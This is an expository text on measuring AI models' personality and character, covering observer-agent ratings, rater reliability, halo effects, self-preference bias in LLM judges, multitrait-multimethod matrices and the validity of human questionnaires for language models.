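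A buyer should look at the items before relying on a scale's name. The honesty scale asks whether the system explains how it processes and stores data, states its limits, and tries to stop users from breaking the law. The item "The system lies to the user" is on the Machiavellianism scale instead, and users often cannot tell whether it is true. Agreeing with almost any item also raises the score for its trait, so a user who tends to agree with statements would give a system high scores for both agreeableness and Machiavellianism.

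APQ scores depend partly on the user. In the third experiment, people who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines gave significantly different Machiavellianism ratings, and this inclination accounted for about 15% of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained. The version of the chatbot made no significant difference to those ratings, although the versions were meant to differ only in how artificial they seemed. To compare models, researchers should assign users to them at random and average many users' ratings for each one. If people instead rate the chatbot they already use, a difference in scores could come from differences between each chatbot's users.

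The seven factors also come from differences between individual users' ratings, mostly of versions of two OpenAI models. Researchers have not yet shown that the default characters of many models vary on the same factors.

### Observer agents with a relationship to the subject

Huang and Hadfi modelled their observers on the informants that psychologists use. The subjects were the 100 GPT-4o agents described earlier, whose self-reports closely matched the personalities in their prompts. Each agent had a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 for each Big Five trait. Its prompt expressed each level with three adjectives, which for level 2 extraversion might be "timid", "silent" and "unsociable".

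Each subject had 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five friends, five relatives and five people from work. For each pair of subject and observer, GPT-4o made up a specific relationship, such as mentor and mentee, and five everyday scenarios. The observer started each conversation, and the two took turns until both indicated that the conversation was over. The observer then rated the subject on the same 50 statements that the subject had answered about itself. It could see its own five conversations with the subject, but not the adjectives in the subject's prompt. Huang and Hadfi averaged the ratings of all 15 observers.

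They also collected human ratings for 16 subject-observer pairs. Two people read each pair's five dialogues and rated the subject on the 50 statements. The table shows how strongly the different scores correlated.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and observers | .55 | .85 | .84 | .84 | .86 |
| People and self-report | −.25 | .47 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
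| People and observers | .48 | .43 | .76 | .85 | .42 |
| One person and another | .31 | .69 | .73 | .59 | .45 |

The observers' ratings agreed with people's ratings better than the self-reports did on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and about equally well on the other two traits. With only 16 cases, though, a correlation of .48 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to .79, so the table alone is weak evidence that observers are better.

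The rating levels provide stronger support. On agreeableness, self-reports differed from human ratings by 1.19 points on average, while observers' ratings differed from them by 0.47. Observers' ratings were also closer to human ratings on the other four traits, and the same was true when Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.

Subjects and observers also disagreed most about agreeableness, which observers rated 0.91 points higher. One subject, Ethan, was prompted to have the lowest possible level of agreeableness. He rated himself 1.7, but his observers rated him 3.0. In a conversation about dividing up a project's resources, he apologised for not being more help and suggested sharing them evenly. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to suit users has biased their self-reports. A simpler explanation is that the training affected Ethan's behaviour. GPT-4o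 followed the prompt when rating itself as Ethan, but it did not play a disagreeable person convincingly.

Ratings also varied with the observer's relationship to the subject. Observers from work rated subjects as slightly more conscientious than friends and relatives did, and as less agreeable than relatives did. The subjects may have behaved differently at work, or the observers may have expected different things of them. Each observer rated only its own conversations, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by having observers also rate one another's transcripts.

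To see how many observers were needed, Huang and Hadfi drew random groups of 1 to 15 observers and correlated each group's average rating with the assigned levels and with the self-reports. For conscientiousness, the correlations rose steeply up to five observers. For neuroticism, they stabilized only with more than seven observers. Huang and Hadfi conclude that five to seven observers are enough. They did not test whether larger groups also come closer to human ratings.

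### What assigned personalities can and cannot test

Huang and Hadfi could compare the ratings with the personalities they had assigned, a standard researchers don't have for a model's default character. But an assigned personality is an instruction, and a subject may not follow it, as Ethan did not. An observer that rated his behaviour accurately would have seemed wrong.

The assigned personalities also probably differed from one another far more than default characters do. If default characters are spread a quarter as widely and the ratings contain as much error, a correlation of .85 falls to about .37. Observers who can easily tell a timid character from a boisterous one may therefore be unable to rank two commercial assistants by caution.

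Applying the method to a default character requires other changes. An assistant has no relatives, so observers should take the roles of real users, such as a customer with a complaint or a student who wants an essay checked. It would also be better to use observer models from several developers, because in the main experiment GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, played the subjects and supplied all the ratings except those from people.

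### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of several raters will be. It needs the reliability of a single rater, r, which is the correlation between two raters' scores across the models. With k raters,

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the formula for Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of items. If one rater's reliability is .20, five raters have a combined reliability of 5 × .20 / (1 + 4 × .20) = .56, and sixteen have 3.2 / 4 = .80. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and doubling the number to 32 raises the reliability only to .89.

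To find the number of raters for a target reliability R, the researcher can rearrange the formula:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

The next table applies both formulas to the agreement between the two people who rated each of Huang and Hadfi's subjects. The last column rounds up to whole raters.

| Trait | One rater | Average of two | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .73 | .84 | 2 |
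| Conscientiousness | .69 | .82 | 2 |
| Agreeableness | .59 | .74 | 3 |
| Neuroticism | .45 | .62 | 5 |
| Openness | .31 | .47 | 9 |

Researchers studying default characters should estimate r in a pilot with the models under study rather than copy these numbers, because people usually agree less when the models differ less. They should also use enough raters for the trait that is hardest to rate. Two raters per model would be enough for extraversion here, but the openness scores would be mostly noise.

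The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. That assumption fails if raters make the same mistake. Suppose the variance in one rater's scores consists of 0.1 from the trait, 0.1 from an error that all raters share, and 0.8 from errors unique to that rater. Two raters then correlate (0.1 + 0.1) / 1 = .20, as before. Averaging sixteen raters shrinks the individual errors to 0.8 / 16 = 0.05 but leaves the shared error at 0.1. The reliability is (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.25 = .80, as the formula predicts, although the trait accounts for only 0.1 / 0.25, or 40%, of the variance. Adding more raters cannot raise that share above 50%.

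Openness in Huang and Hadfi's experiment may be a case of this. The correlation between the observers' average and the assigned level stayed near .60 even with more observers. If the observers' errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced them and the correlation would have risen. The observers must therefore have agreed closely about something other than the assigned level. They may have misread openness in the same way, or the subjects may not have acted as open or as closed as their prompts told them to.

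### Halo and assumed links between traits

Because of the halo effect, a rater who enjoys a friendly, fluent answer may give it a 5 for kindness and then a 5 for honesty without checking its facts. Raters can make a related error when they assume that certain traits go together. A rater who thinks polite people are usually careful may infer carefulness from politeness, even without liking the model overall. Both errors make separate traits look like a single trait.

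Geng and colleagues found that one language model represents the links between traits much as people do. They used millions of volunteers' ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters, on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each pair of scales, they calculated whether characters who scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct write responses typical of each end of each scale, and used its internal activations to calculate how similarly it represented each pair of scales. Across 385 scales, the human and model patterns correlated at .77, and at .71 after they removed pairs with nearly the same meaning.

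The researchers did not test whether the model makes halo errors when it rates someone. They studied a single small model, and some of the links may come from how writers create heroes and villains. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about agreement between people and LLM judges. If both assume that a warm speaker is also honest, they will agree that a warm model is honest even when its facts are wrong.

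The usual remedy is to have different raters judge different traits, so that a rater's impression of kindness cannot directly raise their score for honesty. Raters can also quote the passage that supports each rating, and someone can check the facts before anyone rates honesty. Using separate raters costs more, and it cannot remove an impression that the text makes on everyone, such as when a cheerful tone leads all readers to trust a model.

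Text can mislead raters in the other direction. Geng and colleagues also used the model's activations to infer personality profiles from characters' quoted lines. For 7% of the characters, the profiles on the best-matched scales ran opposite to people's ratings. Little John's blunt lines, for example, made him appear cold and self-interested, although people saw him as a warm companion. A rater who reads only a model's replies could likewise mistake a curt but careful coding assistant for a careless one. Also showing the rater the files and test results would help, at least for tasks that produce them.

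### Judges that favour their own or related outputs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that model judges can favor their own outputs even when the tests are clearly pass or fail. They had 12 models judge whether outputs met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular coding test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

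On the instruction-following criteria, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the coding tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that makes few mistakes can therefore still have a high ratio if most of them are in its own favour. Judges also tended to favour models from their own family.

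Chae and colleagues got a different result with a task that had no correct answer and involved no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, thirty times, and then all ten scored the 300 selections, which weren't labeled with the model that made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on the seven-point scale. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It was almost zero when they excluded the two judges that used very little of the scale's range.

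The difference probably arises because a model can repeat its own mistakes as a judge. If it misreads a coding task, it may write faulty code and then pass that code because it misreads the task again. The same could happen when a model rates honesty. A model that has learned a wrong date would probably accept any answer containing that date as true, and its own answers are especially likely to contain it. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this.

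The most direct remedy is to exclude each judge's scores for models from its own family. But this can skew the averages if some judges are harsher than others. Suppose three judges from different families give average scores of 3.5, 4.5 and 6.0 to work of the same quality. A model rated by all three averages 4.67, while a model related to the harshest judge is rated only by the other two and averages 5.25. Researchers should therefore have every judge rate a common set of outputs from unrelated models. They can then subtract each judge's average on that set from its other scores before combining them.

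A panel of judges from different developers also helps. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. They also found that removing criteria on which judges often disagreed could reduce self-preference. In a character profile, this could remove the most informative statements, since judges may disagree most about subtle cases of honesty or tact. Mixing families is also an imperfect safeguard, because developers may train models on similar data or on one another's outputs.

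These biases can be large enough to change a ranking. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel did. These figures are less certain than those for the coding tests because Pombal and colleagues had no correct verdicts for the conversations and used the panel's majority vote as the standard.

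### The effect of saying whose text it is

A label can change a judge's score even if the text stays the same. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored similarly without labels. They then told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false.

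The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Who had really made the selection changed scores by only 0.02 points. Compared with their earlier scores, six judges scored selections higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label. The other four moved in only one direction or scored lower under both labels.

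The researchers repeated the test with written research proposals, and the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the bias.

The obvious remedy is to remove the labels, including phrases such as "your previous answer", which an automated system may add when it asks a model to review its own work. Prompts for observer agents should also omit such labels, because introducing the subject as "another language model" could affect the ratings before the conversation starts. Chae and colleagues tested only written work, so the size of any such effect in conversation is unknown.

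A text can reveal which model wrote it even without a label. A simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time from the choice of story elements alone, compared with 10% for guessing. Full answers contain many more clues. For the research proposals, Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite every text in a common style. Rewriting is a poor solution for character traits because it may remove the warmth or wordiness that raters are supposed to judge.

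Researchers can measure how much a judge model's scores depend on the stated author. They have the judge score the same small set of outputs three times, in separate conversations: once without a label, once labelled as its own and once labelled as another model's. If the scores change noticeably, the judge is a poor choice for any ratings in which it might recognise the author.

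## Testing whether traits hold together across raters

Suppose 25 models rate themselves on caution and verbosity, and human raters score the same models on the same items. Self-ratings and human ratings correlate .15 for caution and .45 for verbosity. The .45 might reflect something other than verbosity, such as a style that affects everything a model says about itself. Checking this also requires the correlations between the two traits. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a systematic way to compare all these correlations.

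### Reading the matrix

The matrix contains the correlation between every pair of scores, where each score is one trait measured by one method. In studies of AI models, each kind of rater can be a method. The example below uses invented numbers for the 25 models. The numbers in brackets on the diagonal are the reliabilities of the scores.

| | Self: caution | Self: verbosity | Human: caution | Human: verbosity |
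|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: caution | (.95) | | | |
| Self: verbosity | .55 | (.95) | | |
| Human: caution | .15 | .10 | (.60) | |
| Human: verbosity | .20 | .45 | .25 | (.60) |

Campbell and Fiske required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to be significantly above zero. They also required it to be higher than the correlations between different traits, whether those traits were measured by the same method or by different methods.

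| Requirement | Caution (.15) | Verbosity (.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly above zero (about .40 with 25 models) | Fails | Passes |
| Higher than different traits from different raters (.20 and .10) | Fails against .20 | Passes |
| Higher than different traits from the same rater (.55 and .25) | Fails against both | Fails against .55 |

Caution fails all three requirements. A model's self-rated caution predicts people's ratings of its verbosity slightly better than their ratings of its caution. Verbosity meets two requirements but fails the comparison within self-ratings, because models that rate themselves as wordy also tend to rate themselves as cautious.

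The .55 correlation between the two self-ratings may be partly real, since warnings make answers longer. But people who read the answers should then notice the same link, and their ratings of the two traits correlate only .25. A tendency to agree with any statement could explain the gap, because it would raise both self-ratings.

A trait can also fail the comparison within one rater even when it is measured well, because two traits may be related. If honest models really admit their mistakes more often, scores for honesty and for admitting mistakes should correlate highly. A matrix for AI models therefore needs at least two traits that there is little reason to expect to correlate, such as honesty and humour. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the pattern of correlations between traits to be the same within every method, and checking this requires at least three traits.

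The methods have to differ too, so two LLM judges from the same family should not count as two methods. A model's self-ratings and ratings by people who have not seen those self-ratings make a much stronger pair.

### How much 25 models can settle

With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval around verbosity's correlation of .45 runs from about .07 to .72. To calculate it, the researcher converts the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is 0.485 here. The standard error of z is 1 / √(25 − 3) = 0.213, so the limits for z are 0.485 ± 1.96 × 0.213, or 0.067 and 0.903, which the researcher then converts back to correlations. The interval around caution's correlation of .15 runs from −.26 to .51, which includes .45, so caution might converge as well as verbosity does.

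The calculation assumes the models are independent. If models in the same family are so similar that the 25 models carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval around .45 widens to about −.08 to .78. Researchers can test how much any one family affects the results by leaving out each family in turn and recalculating the matrix.

Comparisons between correlations are even less certain than the correlations themselves. None of verbosity's four comparisons, including those it passes, is significant under a standard test that accounts for the score the two correlations share. With the same correlations, the study would need about 50 models to show that .45 is higher than .20, and about 400 to show that it is lower than .55. The "fails" in the table therefore describes these 25 models and is only weak evidence about models in general.

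Larger matrices make chance failures more likely. With five traits and three kinds of rater, there are 15 correlations between different raters' scores for the same trait. Each must be higher than 16 others, for a total of 240 comparisons. Even good measures would probably fail a few of them in a sample of 25, so researchers should publish the whole matrix with intervals instead of a single verdict.

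### Correcting for unreliable ratings

The correction for measurement error that McGrath and colleagues applied to people's questionnaires also works for a matrix of raters. For verbosity, the estimated agreement between self-ratings and human ratings if both were free of random error is .45 / √(.95 × .60), or about .60.

The correction scales up the confidence interval along with the correlation, so .07 to .72 becomes about .09 to .95, but it adds no information about the models. Even this wider interval assumes that the reliabilities are known exactly.

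Correcting for unreliability can also change whether a trait passes. Correcting every entry in the matrix raises the correlation between the two self-rated traits to .58 (.55 / .95), so verbosity, at .60, now passes every comparison. But if the reliability of the human ratings were .70 instead of .60, verbosity's corrected correlation would be .55, and it would fail again. A researcher who estimates reliability from 25 models can't confidently distinguish .60 from .70.

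The correction can also go wrong if the researcher uses the wrong kind of reliability. The reliability has to describe how well scores distinguish the models in the study, and it should count as error everything the researcher wants to remove. Repeating a questionnaire in fresh conversations may give a reliability of .95, but a model's tendency to agree with statements repeats too, so the correction doesn't remove it. A reliability that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. If the researcher used the agreement between two single raters, say .20, when the scores were averages over many raters, verbosity's corrected correlation would be 1.03, which is impossible.

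A buyer who has only the published scores should use the uncorrected .45, because the corrected .60 assumes error-free ratings, which nobody can get. The .60 is useful for deciding whether better ratings would be worth paying for.

### What factor models add

Campbell and Fiske's requirements show whether a trait passes, but not how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the rater. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates these shares. The researcher specifies in advance which hidden factors influence each score, and a program finds the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. In the usual version for this kind of matrix,

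score = a × trait + b × method + error

where the method factor is whatever one kind of rater adds to all its ratings. If every variable has a variance of 1 and the factors are unrelated, a² is the trait's share of the score and b² is the method's.

Suppose self-rated verbosity has a = .6 and b = .7. The trait then accounts for 36% of its variance, the method for 49% and error for the remaining 15%. If human-rated verbosity has a = .7, the two verbosity scores correlate .6 × .7 = .42. Another self-rated trait with b = .7 correlates .7 × .7 = .49 with self-rated verbosity even if the traits are unrelated. Because .42 is less than .49, verbosity would fail the comparison within self-ratings, although the trait accounts for more than a third of the variance in self-rated verbosity.

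The invented matrix is too small for this analysis. Its four scores have only six correlations between them, but the researcher has to estimate eight values of a and b, so many different solutions would fit equally well. Three traits and three kinds of rater give 36 correlations, which is enough in principle to estimate the 24 unknowns (18 values of a and b, three correlations among the traits and three among the methods). But with 25 AI models, the correlations would be too imprecise to estimate so many unknowns reliably. The interval around a correlation of .30, for example, runs from about −.11 to .62. Typical problems are failure to converge, negative variances and correlations above 1. Even a solution that looks sensible could change completely if the researcher removed one or two AI models.

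### Two questionnaires and 1,250 prompts

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues worked around the shortage of models by giving each model many different prompts. They later added newer models, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Meyer and colleagues want this framework re-evaluated because of response bias. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the framework the first "scientifically validated personality test framework" for popular chatbots.

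The 18 models, six base and twelve instruction-tuned, came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each answered two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, along with 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented one item at a time and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

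Every item appeared in 1,250 versions, one for each combination of 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five wordings of the answer scale. The prompt told the model to match its answers to the biography, which might describe someone who likes gardening, photography and baking pies. Each model gave 523,750 answers. The researchers then calculated correlations within each model, treating each combination as one case.

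For convergent validity, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had to correlate at least .60 on average. For discriminant validity, this average had to exceed the correlations between different traits on the two questionnaires by at least .40. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
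| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |

Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, and the numbers in the names are parameters in billions. All six base models failed both tests, with correlations of .05 or less between measures of the same trait. Ten of the twelve instruction-tuned models reached .60. Only five to seven of the 18 models passed the discriminant test. The exact count is unclear because two models are each above the .40 line in one of the preprint's tables and below it in another. Larger instruction-tuned models usually did better.

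Serapio-García and colleagues tested discriminant validity by comparing correlations across the two questionnaires. They did not require a trait to pass the comparison within one questionnaire, the test that verbosity failed in the invented matrix. In GPT-4o, scores for different traits on different questionnaires also correlated .42 on average, although the researchers describe the five traits as only weakly related in people.

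They next tested criterion validity, which is whether a score relates to other characteristics as theory predicts. In people, agreeableness is associated with low aggression, and openness with creativity. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with valuing conformity and .59 with valuing security, in line with research on people. Most of the larger instruction-tuned models did well on these tests, while the base models mostly failed them. Size affected criterion validity less consistently than convergent validity, and Llama 2-Chat 7B's conscientiousness scores were more closely related to valuing achievement than those of the larger Llama models.

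### Why two questionnaires are almost one method

Both questionnaires are self-reports. If a job applicant writes "punctual" on two application forms, the forms agree, but the employer still has only the applicant's word. The 11 other scales are also self-reports, so the criterion results show that a model's statements about itself fit together much as people's do.

The discriminant test catches only some errors in a model's self-description. Suppose each true trait has a variance of 0.1 across prompts, self-praise that affects every trait equally has a variance of 0.3, and noise has a variance of 0.05. Scores for the same trait on two questionnaires then correlate 0.4 / 0.45 = .89, and scores for different traits correlate 0.3 / 0.45 = .67. The difference is only .22, so the model fails. But if the self-praise varies independently for each trait, different traits no longer correlate and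 the difference rises to .89. The model then passes, although self-praise still makes up three-quarters of the variance the questionnaires share.

The researchers recognised this problem and added a check that did not rely on questionnaires. Four models wrote social media posts as 2,250 personas, and a separate text-analysis tool estimated the personas' traits from the posts. These estimates correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 for people in earlier research.

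This is better evidence than a second questionnaire, but the correlation shows only that the model follows its prompt in two kinds of task. In this part of the study, the prompts assigned the traits outright, using phrases such as "a bit timid" to set one of nine levels of intensity. A model that follows such a prompt will both describe itself as timid and write timid posts. People have no such prompt guiding both their questionnaire answers and their posts, so the .38 is not a fair standard for the .67.

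Some of the 50 supposedly generic biographies in the main test also revealed the character's traits. One character says "I'm usually very shy", and another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A model given such a biography needs to infer little to answer consistently about extraversion or neuroticism on two questionnaires.

The 1,250 prompts are not independent, because each of the 50 biographies appears in 25 of them. Counting only the biographies as independent cases widens the 95% interval around the correlation of .90 from .89 to .91 to about .83 to .94. The correlation remains high, so repetition does not explain the result. However, Serapio-García and colleagues considered the variation too far from random for ordinary factor analysis, and they presented the factor analysis they ran as exploratory.

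### Differences within a model and between models

A high correlation across prompts to one model doesn't show whether the same scores can rank different models. In this invented example, three models each play a bold character and a cautious one. Each pair gives self-rated caution first and human-rated caution second.

| | Bold character | Cautious character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 3.5 |
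| Model B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 3.0 |
| Model C | 3.0 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 3.5 | 4.0 / 2.5 |

Within every model, the model itself and the people rating it both score the cautious character two points higher, so they agree on which character is more cautious. But people give the lowest average caution rating to Model C, which rates itself highest. Across the three models, the correlation between average self-ratings and average ratings from people is −1.

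Pooling all six pairs of scores hides the problem because it gives a correlation of .71, which is high because the characters differ more than the models do. A researcher with 50 characters for each of 25 models has 1,250 rows but only 25 models. To test a claim about models, the researcher has to average each model's scores and then correlate the averages.

Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this mistake by analysing each model separately. Their results support the claim that questionnaires can measure the personas some models adopt. They don't show that GPT-4o's default character is more agreeable than Mixtral's, or that a questionnaire could detect such a difference.

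### Personas that are consistent but inaccurate

Comparing less similar methods provides a harder test, even if all the answers still come from one model. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user simulator acts in line with its own description of its character. User simulators are LLMs that play a particular user so that developers can test an assistant.

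One part of the study used 75 well-known personas, 40 fictional and 35 real. Four models played each one from five kinds of description, ranging from dialogue to an explicit list of traits. The researchers measured six facets of the Big Five, including respectfulness, productiveness and creative imagination, by three methods:

- The persona rated itself on 18 items, in five shuffled orders.
- It chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option had a fixed score.
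- It wrote 18 free answers about its behaviour, which an LLM judge scored.

The researchers checked every facet with every pair of methods for each of the 20 combinations of model and description, for a total of 360 tests. Scores for the same facet from two different methods correlated .73 on average. This correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It was higher than the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and higher than those between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three results held in 68% of the tests.

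The failures occurred mostly in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination passed the comparison within a single method only 18% of the time. So even when the average is .73, the methods may barely distinguish a particular facet from the others.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas based on single conversations from two collections of real chats. The average correlations were .69 and .61, compared with .73 for the well-known personas, and 75% and 63% of tests met all three requirements. Personas from the first collection passed more often than the well-known ones despite their lower average correlation, because passing also depends on how strongly different facets correlate.

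For the well-known personas, the researchers had personality votes from visitors to a fan website as an outside standard. The next table compares personas that a model played from an explicit list of traits with those it played from raw dialogue.

| Description given to the model | Self-report and situation choices | Self-report and visitors' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit traits | .92 | .95 |
| Raw dialogue | .68 (fictional), .81 (real) | about .30 |

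When the models were given only dialogue, they still acted much as they said they would, but their self-descriptions matched the votes poorly. A model could produce this result by forming an impression of the character and using it in every task, even if the impression was wrong. The votes are an imperfect standard because visitors rated the five broad traits rather than the six facets, but the same votes agreed very well with the self-reports based on explicit traits.

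Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods may be too high because a single model produced all the answers. They use this agreement to compare ways of describing a persona, and do not claim that it shows how faithfully a persona represents a real person. The same caution applies to testing an AI model's default character when the model both describes itself and chooses what it would do.

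### Factor structures that do not carry over from people

Averages can agree across methods even when the items do not form the traits that the questionnaire names. When psychologists give a questionnaire to a new group, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a score does not have the same meaning in both. If "I feel comfortable around people" correlates with talkativeness in one group but with honesty in another, the same answer is evidence of different traits.

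In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Tom Sühr and three colleagues ran this check on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with the 60-item BFI-2. Each model answered as 100 personas, once with every item in a separate conversation and once with all the items in a single conversation. The researchers then looked for the five groups of items that appear in people's answers. None of the models' answers showed these groups, though GPT-4's showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

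The researchers also used confirmatory factor analysis to test the structure of each trait. The comparative fit index is 1 when the specified factors explain the answers perfectly, and they took .95 as the minimum for a good fit. With a single factor per trait, GPT-4 reached .78 at best and people .79, so neither fitted well. When the researchers divided each trait into the three facets that the BFI-2 is meant to measure, the index rose to .90 for people but was between .39 and .61 for the models.

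The BFI-2's developers had improved the fit for people to roughly acceptable levels by adding a factor for the tendency to agree. For the LLMs, the program could not find a solution to this version. Yet the LLMs' alphas averaged between .70 and .94 across the traits, compared with .87 for people, high enough to pass most reliability checks.

All three models date from 2023, and 100 questionnaires is a small sample for a 60-item analysis. The single-trait analyses are more convincing because they involve only 12 items each. Zierahn and colleagues also found the problem in newer and much broader data, where four of the five traits merged across 244 models. They compared models instead of personas, so the problem doesn't arise only from role-play.

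These results are compatible with the high correlations that Serapio-García and colleagues found. A trait score averages many items, so a few that respond strongly to the persona can make two averages correlate even if other items fall under the wrong trait. In their exploratory factor analysis, more than 72% of IPIP-NEO items fell under the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral's scores on the two questionnaires still had an average correlation of .80.

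Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers should build new tests for AI. Such tests would leave out items that make no sense for a model, but they would still need to be checked with the same matrix.

### Why assigned personas can pass where default characters fail

A model assigned a persona can apply the same instructions to every task. If the prompt describes a shy person, the model can use that description in two questionnaires, a situational choice and a social media post, and all four scores will agree. A model's default character has no such description in the prompt. Its self-descriptions and other behaviour both come from training, which may affect one without the other.

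Personas also make the scores vary more. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that without a persona or a planted first answer, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. The default characters of different models may also be close together. If they were spread only a quarter as widely as a set of personas, and the scores on both questionnaires contained as much error as before, a correlation of .90 between the questionnaires would fall to about .36. For Contreras's 25 default models, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was even lower, at .09.

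Researchers can produce variation in a model's answers that doesn't come from its character. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, covering how useful and easy to use they are and whether the respondent would buy again. Changing the temperature or the random seed made little difference to the answers, so the researchers began each run with a random answer to a randomly chosen question. The model then answered the rest with the earlier answers in view. They report that the models generally met the criteria for convergent and discriminant validity, except that Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity.

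The differences between runs began with a random number, so they cannot reflect differences in a model's opinion of product recommendations. If the planted answer is that recommendations are very useful, a capable model will give later answers that fit, which makes the scores converge. Newer models may pass more easily because they are better at giving consistent answers.

A researcher testing default character should assign no persona, compare models from many developers, and get at least one set of ratings from people or judges who have not seen the self-reports. A developer with only one model can build a matrix by assigning it personas, but it needs ratings of its competitors' models before it can call its own more cautious than theirs.

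## Where models' self-descriptions and outside ratings differ

Suppose six models rate their own patience from 1 to 5, and people rate them on the same items. The two sets of ratings can differ in level, with models rating themselves higher or lower than people rate them. They can also differ in order, if the models that give themselves the highest scores are not the ones that people score highest.

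| | Self-ratings | Ratings by people | Average difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A, B and C | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Models D, E and F | 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 | 0 | −1 |

Models A, B and C all overrate their patience by two points, but the one that rates itself highest is still the most patient of the three. Among models D, E and F, which do not overrate their patience on average, the one that rates itself highest is the least patient.

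A buyer choosing between models mainly needs to know how they rank, while a regulator who sets a minimum score for caution needs to know each model's level of caution, which is harder to check. Researchers can correlate scores from two different questionnaires, but they can subtract one from the other only if the model and its outside raters answered the same items on the same scale.

### A questionnaire about what models do

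*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026), a study of 25 models from 17 developers, provides the most detailed evidence on order. This is the title of the June 2026 version. A later revision corrects a scoring error, and the results below come from that revision unless otherwise noted.

Contreras wanted to know whether self-reports fail because researchers borrow their questionnaires from human psychology. Contreras therefore used a new questionnaire covering twelve kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between LLMs, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Each kind has twenty statements and five scenarios, 300 items in all. The statements describe observable tendencies instead of feelings, and they use "tend to" and "often" instead of "always". One example is "I provide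 more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

Every model answered every item thirty times. Exploratory factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and 100 statements belonged clearly enough to one factor to stay in the questionnaire. All five scales had alphas of at least .930.

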